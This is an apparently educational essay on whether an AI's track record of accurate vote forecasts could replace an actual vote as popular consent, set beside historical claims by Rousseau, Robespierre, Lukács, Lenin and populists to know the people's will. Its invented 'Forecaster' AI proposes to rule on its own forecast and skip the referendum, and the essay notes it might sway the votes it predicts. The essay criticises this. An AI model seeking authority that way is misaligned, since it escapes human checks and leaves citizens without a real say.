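# Whether accurate prediction makes an AI's claim to popular consent different from earlier claims to know the people's will

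## What it means to claim to know a people's will without a vote

Governments that claim popular consent usually point to something people did, such as voting, signing a document or swearing an oath. Some rulers and parties have claimed consent without any such act, saying they already knew what the people willed. Rousseau's idea of the general will, which is what a people wills as a body for its common good rather than the sum of private wishes, has lent itself to such claims. So has Lenin's idea of a vanguard party, which claims to act for a class because it understands the class's interests better than most people in that class do.

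A very capable AI could also claim to know the people's will without a vote. It could forecast how people would vote on whether it should govern, show a long list of earlier forecasts that came true, and ask to govern based on the new one. Anyone could check the earlier forecasts against the results, so the AI's claim seems much better supported than a ruler's word. Judging how much better requires separating several ideas that people mix together when they talk about "what the people want."

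### Assent and consent

Maya wants to borrow her neighbour Tom's car on Saturday. If she asks and he says yes, she has his *given assent*, agreement that a person expresses, for instance by speaking, signing or voting yes. If she doesn't ask, because Tom has said yes all thirty times before and she is sure he would again, she has *predicted assent*, a forecast that a person (or a people) would agree if asked. If Tom has always said no, but Maya tells herself that he would agree if he thought clearly about how rarely he drives, she is relying on *hypothetical consent*, agreement that someone would give under stated conditions but has not given.

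Strictly speaking, predicted assent is a forecast about one kind of hypothetical consent, since "if asked" is also a condition. But that condition changes only whether someone asks Tom, not Tom himself, so Maya can check her prediction by asking him. Asking him would not tell her what he would say if he thought more clearly.

Saying yes does not always create consent, meaning an agreement that changes what other people may rightly do. A. John Simmons, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), lists five conditions for binding consent. The person must know the crucial facts, intend to consent, be competent to do so and do so voluntarily, and the content must be acceptable (most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave). Someone who says yes at gunpoint has given assent but is not bound by it. A person can also consent tacitly, by staying silent, but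 only if they face a clear choice without coercion and their silence is a way of making it. A ruler therefore cannot count a population's silence as consent if nobody has offered the people a choice.

Simmons also sorts hypothetical consent by its conditions. It may be ideal (what fully rational people would consent to), counterfactual (what real people could or would have consented to, had someone pressed them) or dispositional (what real people would have consented to, had they been able). The usual dispositional case is an unconscious patient who needs treatment. On his account, only dispositional consent seems to justify an act by consent. Appeals to the other two forms are arguments that the arrangement is best or acceptable, whatever anyone consented to. Maya's forecast and the AI's are counterfactual, because Tom and most electorates are able to give or refuse consent themselves.

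The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin shared the suspicion, writing in *The Original Position* (1973), a critique of John Rawls's theory of justice, that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". He too made an exception for a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding and has every reason to think he would accept a transfusion. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), David Enoch traces the suspicion to the idea that consent is a normative power, an ability to change what others may do, which has its effect only when someone exercises it. Philosophers have not settled the matter, and Enoch himself defends a limited moral role for hypothetical consent.

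### Judging one's own claim

*Self-certification* means that a ruler judges whether its own claim to rule is valid. The obvious objection is that such a ruler will cheat. A stronger objection holds even if the ruler is honest, and English law has worked out in some detail how it applies to judges.

The House of Lords decided *Dimes v Proprietors of Grand Junction Canal and others* in 1852. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, had upheld a judgment in favour of a canal company in which he held substantial shares. Lord Campbell said nobody could suppose that this interest had influenced Cottenham in the slightest. The Lords still disqualified him, without asking whether a reasonable man would consider him biased. In a dictum that the New Law Journal quotes, Campbell said courts should hold "sacred" the old rule against judging a case in which one has a stake.

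Unlike Cottenham, Lord Hoffmann had no money at stake when he heard the case of Augusto Pinochet, the former head of state of Chile, whom Spain wanted to try for torture and murder. In November 1998 the Lords ruled by three to two that Pinochet had no immunity from arrest, with Hoffmann in the majority. Hoffmann was an unpaid director of a charity controlled by Amnesty International, which had joined the case to argue against Pinochet. Three weeks later the Lords set their own order aside. Pinochet had not alleged that Hoffmann was actually biased, and the House of Lords (1999) explained that he did not need to, because a relevant interest disqualifies a judge "without any investigation" into the likelihood of bias, unless the judge has made sufficient disclosure.

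These are rules for courts, and constitutional principles shouldn't be derived directly from them, but their reasoning also applies to rulers. An honest ruler who examines its own right to rule and a dishonest one who only pretends to will both announce that the right is valid, and outsiders can't tell from the announcement which ruler they have. A ruler's report on its own honesty would have the same problem. The objection is therefore to letting a ruler judge its own right to rule, and it holds even when the ruler is honest and its verdict is correct. An election meets this objection by leaving the verdict to people other than the candidate.

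### Checkable, checked, passed

A claim is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would show it to be false. The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) used this property to distinguish science from other kinds of theory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he admired the risk in Einstein's general relativity, which predicted how far the light of distant stars would shift as it passed the sun. Newton's mechanics gave a different figure, so when Arthur Eddington measured the shift during the eclipse of 1919, at least one of the two had to fail. Popper found no such risk in psychoanalysis, which could explain a man who drowns a child as easily as a man who dives in to save it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes such theories as "amenable only to confirmation".

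When people praise a claim as testable, they may mean that someone could check it, that someone has checked it, or that it passed. Einstein's figure for how much the sun's gravity bends starlight was already falsifiable in 1918, before anyone had checked it. Copernicus's sun-centred theory at first made no prediction that could have refuted it, and it became testable only when later astronomers worked out how to test it.

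A president who says the nation is behind him and blames every protest on foreign agents has made a claim that no observation could refute. If he instead says he would win 60% of the vote tomorrow, then calls off the election, his claim is falsifiable but untested. Holding the election would test it, and the claim would pass only if he won close to 60%.

People disagree about how much passing a test supports a theory. Popper thought that evidence never gives grounds for believing a theory true, or even likely to be true, and that passing a test shows only that the theory has not yet been refuted. People who plan around a weather forecast assume that past accuracy is a reason to trust it. A defender of rule by forecast has to assume the same, since past success is most of the evidence such a ruler could offer.

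### An invented case: the Forecaster

In a hypothetical case, an AI system called the Forecaster has forecast 200 referendums. It published each forecast before the polls opened, and ordinary election officials counted the votes. It named the winner in 194 of them (97%), and its forecasts of the Yes share missed by an average of 2 percentage points. The Forecaster now predicts that 58% would vote Yes in a referendum on whether it should have authority to govern. It proposes to rule on the basis of that forecast, without a vote.

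The Forecaster's record is good, and 58% is eight points clear of a tie, four times the average miss. But the record and the average miss come from forecasts that officials checked. Officials could check the forecast about the Forecaster's own authority the same way, by holding the referendum, but the proposal is to skip it. The 194 earlier successes may be a reason to believe this forecast, but it would remain untested. Outsiders vouched for the record, while only the Forecaster vouches for this last forecast, and it stands to gain control of the government if the forecast is accepted.

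The 58% forecast also implies that 42% would vote No. After an ordinary referendum, most people think the result binds the losers, and political philosophers have long asked why. Simmons suggests that a majority's authority over a person seems to depend on that person's prior consent to majority rule. If he is right, the 42% are bound only if they agreed beforehand to let a majority decide. They would presumably have agreed to accept a majority of votes, and would have to agree separately to accept a forecast of one.

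One question is whether the Forecaster's record makes its claim different in kind from the claims of earlier rulers who said they knew the people's will. Another is whether anyone has consented if the forecast is right and 58% would vote Yes. The answers can differ. A statistician might accept that the Forecaster knows how the vote would go, as no earlier ruler did, but deny that this knowledge gives anyone permission to govern. Someone else might think that a certain enough prediction could replace a vote, but doubt that 200 referendums on other subjects make this prediction certain enough.

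### The debate over AI authority

Whether an AI could govern legitimately is already under discussion. One close treatment is Rost's (2026) preprint, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, imagines an AI far more capable than any human institution, with authority over a limited domain such as checking compliance with treaties. Humans can suspend or dissolve its role and must reauthorise it periodically. Rost also assumes the AI at least tries to do its job.

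The paper judges this arrangement by six criteria: legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (whether humans can correct the system or shut it down), non-domination (whether anyone has uncontrolled power to interfere with others), subsidiarity (whether decisions stay at the lowest level that can make them effectively) and institutional resilience. The arrangement fails four of them for structural reasons. Better institutional design might fix the failures of subsidiarity and resilience, but Rost thinks those of legitimacy and non-domination would require new political theory.

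Rost's account of legitimacy starts from Rawls's requirement that rulers justify their power by reasons that citizens can follow. An AI's reasoning may be merely opaque because nobody yet has the tools to read it, a problem engineers may solve. It may also be incomprehensible, so that humans could not follow it even with full access. Rost expects it to be incomprehensible, since an AI that governs better by thinking in ways humans cannot would lose its advantage if it were limited to human ways of thinking. Better results do not remove the need for reasons citizens can follow, because superior knowledge does not by itself give anyone the right to command. The philosopher David Estlund calls assuming otherwise the expert/boss fallacy. Rost's example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a program's predictions of reoffending to inform a sentence but not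 to determine it.

The philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception" offers a more promising basis for the Forecaster's authority. On this view, an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have, and people can judge this from its track record without understanding its reasoning. Rost objects that a far more capable AI could anticipate and shape the measures by which people judge it. This objection is weaker against the Forecaster, because anyone can compare a forecast with a count of ballots, but the Forecaster might still influence the votes it forecasts.

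Rost's negative verdict may partly reflect the choice of tests, which come largely from democratic and republican theory. Rost raises this objection and replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing bodies such as central banks, whereas a rigged framework would fail every such body. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a system beyond human understanding could ever have passed. In any case, Rost does not discuss forecasts of consent, and the AI in the paper needs renewed human authorisation, which the Forecaster proposes to do without.

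*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) takes a sociological approach, examining when people recognise authority as rightful. It argues that governance must appear reasoned, authored and answerable, and that even correct decisions look arbitrary without comprehensible justifications. By that standard, a bare figure of 58% would be a poor basis for ruling, however accurate, because it gives the governed no reasons.

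No author seems to defend rule by forecast outright, so the strongest argument for it has to be assembled from work written for other purposes. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) makes the boldest claim, that if AI agents modelled people's beliefs accurately, it would be possible in theory to hold an "election" on every decision, with the agents voting on people's behalf. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) tries something in this direction, using more than 50,000 AI personas to estimate how abstainers would have voted across 363 scenarios of national elections and participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Low turnout makes the idea appealing. In the Swiss town of Aarau, about 12% of eligible voters (1,703 of 14,310) took part in one such budget vote.

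Some of the public also supports giving AI a role in political decisions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which more than 60% of the sample would approve of giving AI 25% of the weight in decisions and politicians 75%. The paper also describes personal AI agents that could vote on citizens' behalf, and the "AI mayor" of Tama, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, whose support fell in later elections. The Forecaster's proposal goes much further than any of these. Politicians would keep most of the weight in the survey's arrangement, each citizen would control their own agent, and the mayor of Tama had to stand for election.

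Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, come closest to the whole idea, but they reject it. They recall Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), in which a computer briefly interviews a single "voter of the year" and decides who will run the country. They would let AI summarise opinion to help citizens understand one another and themselves, but they warn against using the results for binding decisions. They argue that the collective will is indeterminate because it does not exist independently of the procedures people use to express it. That is a serious objection to a ruler who claims to have measured the people's will. The Forecaster's claim is narrower. It predicts the result of one definite procedure, a referendum on a fixed question, and that prediction can be clearly right or wrong. But if Revel and Pénigaud are correct, holding the referendum is part of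 what would make the answer the people's own, and the Forecaster proposes not to hold it.

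## Earlier claims to know the popular will and how they met or avoided tests

Some older claims to know the people's will could be tested. In revolutionary France, deputies who said they spoke for the people voted down a proposal to consult them. The Bolsheviks let a national election go ahead in 1917, lost it, and gave reasons for rejecting the result. The Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács described a kind of class consciousness that no vote or survey could contradict. Rousseau's theory requires people to vote, although he is often blamed for all such claims.

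### Rousseau's requirement of a free vote

Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), distinguishes the general will from the "will of all", the sum of what people want for themselves. Suppose twenty families fish the same lake. Each would like to catch as much as it can, but if all of them did, the lake would soon be empty. All twenty also want fish next year, so the general will is to limit the catch, even if every family would like an exemption. Rousseau holds that the general will is always right but that people can be wrong about what it is. He thinks they judge best when they are well informed and no faction is big enough to dominate the vote.

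The most troublesome passage is in the chapter *Voting*, in Book IV, where Rousseau asks how someone who votes against a law and loses can be free while obeying it. He answers that citizens vote on whether a proposal conforms to the general will, not on whether they like it, and the count of votes reveals whether it does. If Anna votes against the catch limit and loses by fourteen to six, she learns that she was mistaken about the general will. Rousseau adds that if her side had won, she would have got the opposite of what she really willed and would not have been free.

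This can sound like permission for any ruler to tell his opponents that they secretly agree with him. But Anna learns of her mistake from a count, and a ruler who skips the count has no basis for telling her the same thing. (Some readers, following the mathematician Condorcet, treat Rousseau's voters as fallible judges whose combined verdict is evidence about the common good.)

Rousseau applies the rule even to someone with extraordinary knowledge. He writes that finding the best rules for a society would take a superior intelligence that saw all human passions without feeling any, and that knew human nature thoroughly without sharing it. This figure, whom he calls the legislator, is similar to the Forecaster. The legislator drafts laws but has no right to enact them. The people cannot give that right away even if they want to, because nobody can be sure that a particular will matches the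 general will "until it has been put to the free vote of the people". Even the decemvirs, the ten men who drew up laws for early Rome, told the Romans that no proposal could become law without their consent.

Rousseau sets a stricter rule for founding a state, which requires everyone's agreement. He says that people who refuse are left out of the contract, as foreigners among citizens. If handing government to the Forecaster amounted to founding a new state, 58% would not be enough for Rousseau, whether officials counted the votes or the Forecaster predicted them.

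Rousseau's theory still leaves room for people who would rather not hold a vote. He admits that counting votes works only while the qualities of the general will remain in the majority, but he gives no procedure for finding out whether they do, so anyone who dislikes a result can say that the majority has lost them. The outward signs he offers are unreliable by his own account. Near-unanimity suggests a healthy state, but unanimity also returns when fear and flattery turn votes into acclamation, as in the Roman senate under the emperors. He also lets a ruler's commands pass for the general will when the people are free to object but stay silent.

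The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933, drew on Rousseau but argued in the 1926 preface to *The Crisis of Parliamentary Democracy* that acclamation could express the people's will as well as a secret ballot, and perhaps better. Rousseau had treated acclamation as a symptom of servitude. Maximilien Robespierre, a far more devoted reader of Rousseau than Schmitt, had argued against a popular vote when his opponents proposed one in 1792.

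### The Convention declines to ask the people about the king

In September 1792, weeks after an insurrection in Paris had brought down the monarchy, French voters elected a National Convention, which put Louis XVI on trial that December. On 27 December the deputy Jean-Baptiste Salle proposed that the Convention rule on the king's guilt but leave his punishment to the primary assemblies, the local meetings at which citizens voted. Many of the Girondins, a loose group of deputies at odds with the Paris radicals, supported this "appeal to the people". Some probably hoped it would save the king's life.

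Robespierre answered the next day that the appeal would bring civil war while France was already fighting foreign armies. He said royalists and schemers would dominate the meetings, since farmers and artisans could not leave their work for days of debate and the soldiers were away at the frontier. He also argued that the people had already given their verdict by rising against the king, and had sent the Convention to finish the job. Virtue, he added, had always been in the minority, and he gave Socrates as an example.

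Much of this is a reasonable complaint about procedure, since a vote that leaves out soldiers and favours people with time to spare is a poor measure of what a nation wants. But the remark about virtue would count against any vote, however well run. If the virtuous are always a minority, losing a vote is no evidence that Robespierre has misjudged what a virtuous people would want.

The Girondin orator Pierre Vergniaud replied on 31 December that representatives' decisions have the force of law only because they are presumed to express the general will. The people therefore keep the right to say whether that presumption is correct. On this view, representatives may act on a prediction of what the people want, provided the people can overrule it. Vergniaud also mocked the idea of a virtuous minority by pointing out that Catiline, who conspired against the Roman republic, had been in a minority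 too, and so were kings.

Bertrand Barère, who spoke against the appeal on 4 January 1793, argued that the people could ratify laws, but that deciding what to do with Louis was a measure of public safety and not a law. He could have cited Rousseau, who held that the general will "cannot pronounce on a man or a fact". But if one man's fate is not a matter for the general will, the Convention's deputies could not claim to be carrying out that will when they sentenced Louis.

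On 15 January the Convention rejected the appeal by 424 votes to 287 (some counts differ by a few votes). In the vote on the penalty, 361 of 721 deputies chose death without conditions, a majority of one. Another 26 chose death but asked for a debate on delaying it. Louis was guillotined on 21 January.

Robespierre claimed that the people had already condemned the king. A national vote could have tested this, but his side chose not to hold one, and nobody knows how the country would have voted. His long list of reasons why the wrong people would turn up suggests that he was not confident of the result. A national vote was possible despite the war, because that same summer the Convention sent a new constitution to the primary assemblies. Many of them voted openly or by acclamation, and the Convention reported about 1.8 million votes in favour and fewer than 20,000 against. In October it suspended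 the constitution until peace came.

### Lukács and what workers would think

Robespierre could have lost his vote, but Georg Lukács, a Hungarian philosopher who served as a commissar in his country's short-lived communist government of 1919, developed an account of what a class wills that no vote could disprove. Many workers had not behaved as Marxists expected. Westerman (2010), in *The Reification of Consciousness*, describes Lukács's 1923 book as an attempt to understand why the proletariat, the class of wage workers, refused to rise in support of revolutionary regimes in Germany and Hungary.

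Lukács (1920) argues in *Class Consciousness* that there are only a few basic positions in the process of production, such as wage worker or owner, and that each brings certain interests. A theorist can then infer what people in a given position would think and feel if they could assess their situation and the interests arising from it. For him, class consciousness consists of these appropriate and rational reactions, which the theorist "imputes" to the position. It is therefore "neither the sum nor the average" of what the class's members actually think.

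Suppose a polling company interviews 1,000 steelworkers and 800 of them oppose a revolution. A follower of Lukács can accept this result and keep the theory, which concerns what the steelworkers would think if they fully understood their position. Nobody has shown that they do. The company could try to teach them by giving a randomly chosen half a year of classes in history and economics, then asking again. If those workers now favoured revolution, the theory would seem to have passed the test. If they still opposed it, the follower could say that the classes were bad or that the workers had not yet understood. Ruling out that reply would require a measure of full understanding that did not depend on the workers reaching the expected conclusion, and Lukács's definition does not provide one.

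Lukács's defenders can answer that he was not describing opinion. He insists that class consciousness is distinct from the ideas people actually have, which he treats as raw material for historical analysis. Westerman notes the likeness to Max Weber's ideal types, simplified models that help sociologists explain why groups act as they do. An economist can likewise keep a model of a rational shopper after finding that some people buy on impulse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Georg Lukács* also points out that he thought workers were capable of understanding society, but not that they understood it just because they were workers. He would therefore expect a poll to show that most of them don't.

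This is a good defence of imputed consciousness as a tool for explaining history, but it makes the concept useless as evidence of consent. A model of what workers would think under ideal conditions fits Simmons's ideal form of hypothetical consent, which doesn't show that anyone agreed to anything. Lukács does make one claim about real events, that imputed consciousness determines a class's historically significant actions "in the last resort". A working class that never acted on it would count against this claim, but he doesn't say by when it must act.

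Somebody also has to say what the imputed thoughts are, and asking the workers doesn't settle it. According to Westerman, critics charge that Lukács's theory lets a small group claim unlimited authority in the workers' name because of its superior knowledge. Westerman thinks this charge rests on a misreading, and that Lukács's theory of the party was less like Lenin's than most readers suppose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says Lukács moved between trust in the workers' spontaneous action and an elitist view of the party, without reaching a consistent position. So it is unclear how much party rule he meant to justify, but a party could use his definition to overrule the workers.

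### The election the Bolsheviks lost

Lenin made a much plainer claim in September 1917, when he wrote to his party's leaders that the majority of the people were on the Bolsheviks' side. In the same letter, he called it naive to wait for a formal majority before taking power. The Bolsheviks took power on 25 October. Elections began on 12 November for a Constituent Assembly, which both liberals and socialists had expected to settle Russia's future. (Dates up to the end of the Assembly follow the calendar Russia then used, which ran thirteen days behind the modern one.)

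About 42 million people voted. According to Lewis Siegelbaum's essay *Constituent Assembly*, the factions of the Socialist-Revolutionaries (SRs), a party based among the peasants, took roughly half the votes. The Bolsheviks took about ten million, or 24%, including about half of the soldiers' votes. The Kadets, the main liberal party, won 5%, and most of the rest went to parties of national minorities and smaller socialist and non-socialist groups. The election tested whether most of the people backed the Bolsheviks, and it clearly showed that they did not.

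Lenin first responded by ranking the people's interests above their votes. In a speech on 1 December, published under the title *Meeting Of The All-Russia Central Executive Committee* (1917), he defended a decree that declared the Kadets enemies of the people and ordered the arrest of their leaders. He granted that, class war aside, nobody yet knew of a "more perfect institution" than the Constituent Assembly for determining the people's will. But he said that the people's interests stood above those of any democratic institution, and that once the Bolsheviks explained this, "the people will approve our action". He didn't say when this approval would come or how anyone could check it.

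Less than two weeks later, Lenin set out a fuller case in the nineteen points of *Theses On The Constituent Assembly* (1917). The best of them concerns the party lists. People voted for a party's list of candidates, and Lenin argued that the results reflect the people's will only if the lists match the real divisions among the people. The SRs had submitted united lists in mid-October. In November the party split into Left SRs, who supported the October revolution, and Right SRs, who opposed it. A peasant who voted for a united SR list could not show which side he supported, and he might have helped elect deputies from the other side.

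That is a real defect, and Lenin seems to have recognized it before he saw the election results. Trotsky later recalled that in the first days after the seizure of power Lenin wanted to postpone the elections, partly so that parties could draw up new lists, but his colleagues disagreed.

How much the defect mattered depends partly on how many SR voters preferred the Left SRs. In the incomplete returns that Lenin himself used two years later, the Bolsheviks had 25% of the vote and the SRs, including their Ukrainian and other national parties, had 58%. For the Bolsheviks and Left SRs together to reach a majority, about 44% of SR voters would have had to prefer the Left, which is possible. But separate SR lists would not in themselves have added any votes to the Bolsheviks' 25%, so the argument might support a coalition's claim to a majority but not the claim Lenin had made in September.

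His other arguments are weaker. He says that most voters could not yet know the full significance of the October revolution and had not seen the new government's efforts to make peace. But every electorate votes before it knows what will happen next, so a government could use this argument to throw out any election it lost. He also says that the revolution's interests stand higher than the Assembly's formal rights. If so, it hardly matters whether the party lists were accurate, because accurate lists would not have given the Assembly any right to overrule the Bolsheviks.

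Lenin did propose new elections, the natural remedy for bad lists, but on the condition that the Assembly first recognise Soviet power "unreservedly", along with its policies on peace, land and workers' control of industry. Soviet power meant government by the soviets, the councils of workers', soldiers' and peasants' deputies that the Bolsheviks now led. Voters could then have chosen different deputies but could not have voted out the government. If the Assembly refused, Lenin wrote, the Soviet government would settle the crisis by revolutionary means.

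The Assembly met on 5 January 1918, the same day soldiers fired on a march supporting it. According to Siegelbaum, some seven hundred delegates chose the Right SR leader, Victor Chernov, as president, approved an armistice and issued a land law before the soldiers and Red Guards around the building told them to adjourn. The next day Red Guards kept them out, on orders from the soviets' Central Executive Committee. Siegelbaum also notes, in Lenin's favor, that the Bolshevik decrees on land and peace had made the Assembly matter less to many workers and soldiers, and that few people rallied to the rival government the Right SRs set up on the Volga. But people could lose interest in the Assembly without approving of those who closed it, and their silence after armed men shut it fell well short of the free choice that tacit consent requires.

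### Lenin's second reading of the returns

By the end of 1919 Lenin had stopped arguing that the election misrepresented opinion. In *The Constituent Assembly Elections and the Dictatorship of the Proletariat* (1919), he analyzed returns from 54 of the 79 constituencies, covering 36 million votes, and asked how the Bolsheviks, with a quarter of the votes, had beaten parties with three-quarters.

He explained the Bolsheviks' ability to hold power by where their votes were. They had won 50% in the city of Moscow, against 8% for the SRs, and 45% in Petrograd, against 16%. They took about two-thirds of the soldiers' votes on the Western Front, close to the main cities, but only about 15% on the distant Romanian front. The counter-revolutionary armies later did best in the regions where the Bolsheviks had polled worst, such as Siberia and Ukraine (10% each). The explanation is rather good, and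 it depends on the returns being accurate.

Lenin now denied that votes should decide who governs. He wrote that universal suffrage is an "index" of how well each class understands its problems, but that the class struggle, including civil war, solves them. He thought it absurd to wait for a majority under capitalism, when the wealthy controlled the means of persuasion. The workers' party should take power first and then win the majority by giving people what they needed. His main example was the decree that gave landowners' estates to the peasants, which the Bolsheviks had copied word for word from peasant demands printed in an SR newspaper. He said that many of the party's future allies "never declare in advance" for its rule, and only later learn from experience that it is "inevitable, proper and legitimate".

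So Lenin was again predicting assent, and this time the prediction was easier to test. If experience convinces people, a free election held afterward should show it. As evidence, he said that peasants in Siberia, the Urals and Ukraine had turned to the White generals Kolchak and Denikin, found their rule worse, and then welcomed the Red Army. That is some evidence that they preferred the Reds to the Whites, but it does not show that they would have chosen Bolshevik rule over, say, the SRs, whom most of them had voted for.

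In March 1921, sailors of the Baltic Fleet at Kronstadt, the naval base outside Petrograd, demanded new elections to the soviets by secret ballot. They said the existing soviets no longer expressed the will of workers and peasants. Lenin had estimated that the fleet gave the Bolsheviks about 120,000 votes in 1917. The Bolshevik government sent troops across the ice to crush the revolt and never held the elections, which could have shown whether workers and peasants still supported it.

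### Luxemburg's and Popper's objections

Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-German revolutionary who supported the October revolution, answered Trotsky's version of the argument about lists in *The Russian Revolution*. She wrote it in a German prison in 1918, and it was published in 1922, after her death. If the Assembly was out of date, she wrote, the Bolsheviks should have called new elections without delay. Trotsky had instead concluded from the faults of one assembly that any assembly chosen by general election was useless. She also thought he exaggerated how fixed a parliament is, since public feeling keeps pressing on deputies after they take their seats. She warned that without general elections and a free press, a few party leaders would end up ruling while a selected group of workers met now and then to applaud them.

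Her own practice was less consistent. After her release from prison in November 1918, she opposed the plan to hand power in Germany to a national assembly and called for rule by workers' councils. Lukács replied to her pamphlet in an essay dated January 1922, which he included in *History & Class Consciousness* (1923). He argued that freedom has to serve the rule of the proletariat, not the reverse. On that view, a vote against the party is a reason to restrict voting, so an election can do little to test the party's claim to know the people's will.

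Karl Popper thought that Marxism, unlike psychoanalysis, had once risked being wrong. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) he says that some early Marxist predictions, such as those about the character of the coming social revolution, were testable, and that events falsified them. Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree, which in Popper's view made the theory impossible to refute.

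Reinterpreting a failed prediction can be legitimate, as Popper knew. When nineteenth-century astronomers found Uranus straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted, they supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They could test this explanation by calculating where the planet should be, and in 1846 they found Neptune there. Lenin's argument about the lists is also testable in principle, since it implies that an election with separate SR lists would have gone differently, but he did not test it. The argument that most voters had not yet understood the revolution is untestable because it gives no time or sign by which anyone could tell that they had.

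Popper's verdict fits Lenin's conduct better than it fits some of his writing. His claims of September 1917 and December 1919 were both testable. The first failed, and his government never allowed a test of the second.

### Populists and the "real people"

Leaders who compete in regular elections can also put the people's supposed will above the vote count. The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller, in *What Is Populism?* (2016), defines populists as politicians who claim that they alone represent the people. This is a moral claim about who belongs to the people, so opponents and their voters don't count as evidence against it. On this view, a populist loses only because the "real people" stayed silent or somebody stopped them from speaking.

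One of Müller's examples is Viktor Orbán, who said after losing Hungary's 2002 election that the nation cannot be in opposition. Another is Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who lost Mexico's 2006 presidential election by about half a percentage point and said that a victory of the right was morally impossible. No recount could have disproved that claim. But he also demanded a full recount and alleged fraud, which might have been true and which officials could check. The electoral tribunal ordered a recount at about 9% of polling stations and upheld the result, and he then had his supporters proclaim him the "legitimate president".

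Müller does not think that speaking for the people is itself the problem, since every democratic politician does it. He argues that politicians who are not populists treat what they say about the people's wishes as something like a hypothesis, which an election can show to be wrong. He also denies that populists follow Rousseau, whose general will requires citizens to take part in forming it. Populists think they can work out what the people want from an idea of what a true Hungarian or a true American is. They often support referendums, but on Müller's account they want voters to confirm an answer the leader has already announced.

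## The case that a testable forecast is a different kind of claim

Democratic politicians may treat their claims about the people's wishes as hypotheses, as Müller says, but they rarely put numbers on them. The Forecaster gives numbers, and officials it did not control counted the votes. Its defenders would say this makes its claim a different kind from Robespierre's, whatever one thinks of rule by forecast.

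Robespierre could go on believing that the people had condemned the king, because he had named no result that would have proved him wrong. If the Forecaster predicts that 58% will vote Yes and 45% do, it has made a public mistake, and no argument about the voters' true interests will turn 45 into 58. A long record is also hard to get by luck. Someone who tosses a coin has one chance in 1,024 of naming ten winners in a row. (If a thousand people toss coins, it's more likely than not that at least one of them will manage it, so a short record that somebody picks out afterwards proves little.)

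This advantage comes from the claim being testable, not from an AI making it, since humans can make both testable and untestable claims. When Lenin wrote in September 1917 that the majority was on the Bolsheviks' side, he made a testable claim, which a count then refuted.

### Scoring a forecast

Counting correct winners is a crude test, because it gives a hesitant guess and a confident one the same credit. In 1950 Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the United States Weather Bureau, proposed a score for forecasts stated as probabilities. For a yes-or-no event, the usual modern version is

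(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance to something that happens scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it doesn't happen, she scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. If she always says 90% and is right 90% of the time, she averages 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

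The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for saying what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks a referendum has a 70% chance of passing. If she says 70%, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100% to impress people, she can expect 0.30. In general, someone who believes the chance is q and states p can expect (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q.

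Forecasters also want good *calibration*, a match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. But calibration alone isn't very useful. Suppose 90 of 100 referendums pass. One forecaster gives each a 90% chance of passing. She is perfectly calibrated and her average score is 0.09, but her forecasts don't indicate which ten will fail. A second forecaster gives 80 of them a 100% chance, and all 80 pass. He gives the other 20 a 50% chance, and ten pass. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his average score is better, at 0.05, because he has narrowed the doubtful cases down to 20.

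Anyone who knew that nine in ten such referendums pass could have matched the first forecaster's 0.09, even though that score is much better than 0.25. A record therefore means little until someone compares it with a simple rule's score on the same events. For elections, an obvious rule is to follow the final polls. If that rule gave the right winner in 190 of the Forecaster's 200 referendums, its 194 is a small improvement on what any newspaper reader could do, but if the rule was right in only 150, the Forecaster's predictions contain information that the polls lack.

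(The Forecaster's 58% is a predicted share of the vote and not a probability. To get a Brier score for it, the Forecaster would also have to state how likely it thinks a Yes majority is, and somebody would have to hold the referendum.)

This arithmetic can't be applied to Lukács's imputed class consciousness. A follower of Lukács could say he was 90% sure that steelworkers who fully understood their position would want a revolution, but no election, poll or strike would supply a value for o.

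### Gallup against the Literary Digest

Opinion pollsters were making testable claims about the public mind long before AI. In the United States, the magazine *The Literary Digest* ran the best-known early poll by mailing postcards and counting those that came back. It named the winner of five presidential elections in a row, from 1916 to 1932, but the historian Jill Lepore says in the Shorenstein Center's *Theodore H. White Lecture* (2015) that it regularly got the popular vote wrong. By 1932 its mailing list had 20 million names, mostly from telephone directories and car registrations. Relying on these sources became a serious fault as the Depression deepened, because Franklin Roosevelt's supporters were much less likely than other people to own a telephone or a car.

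George Gallup, who worked in advertising and had a doctorate in applied psychology, noticed the fault and questioned a far smaller group chosen to resemble the electorate. In 1936 he predicted that Roosevelt would beat Alf Landon, and also that the *Digest* would wrongly forecast a Landon landslide. Roosevelt carried 46 of the 48 states, and the *Digest* soon folded. *Are Opinion Polls Useful?*, a 1946 pamphlet from the American Historical Association, cited this in arguing that a poll's existence depends on its record of accuracy. It also suggested that statisticians with no connection to the polls might audit them, which would partly solve the problem of self-certification because pollsters would no longer judge their own methods.

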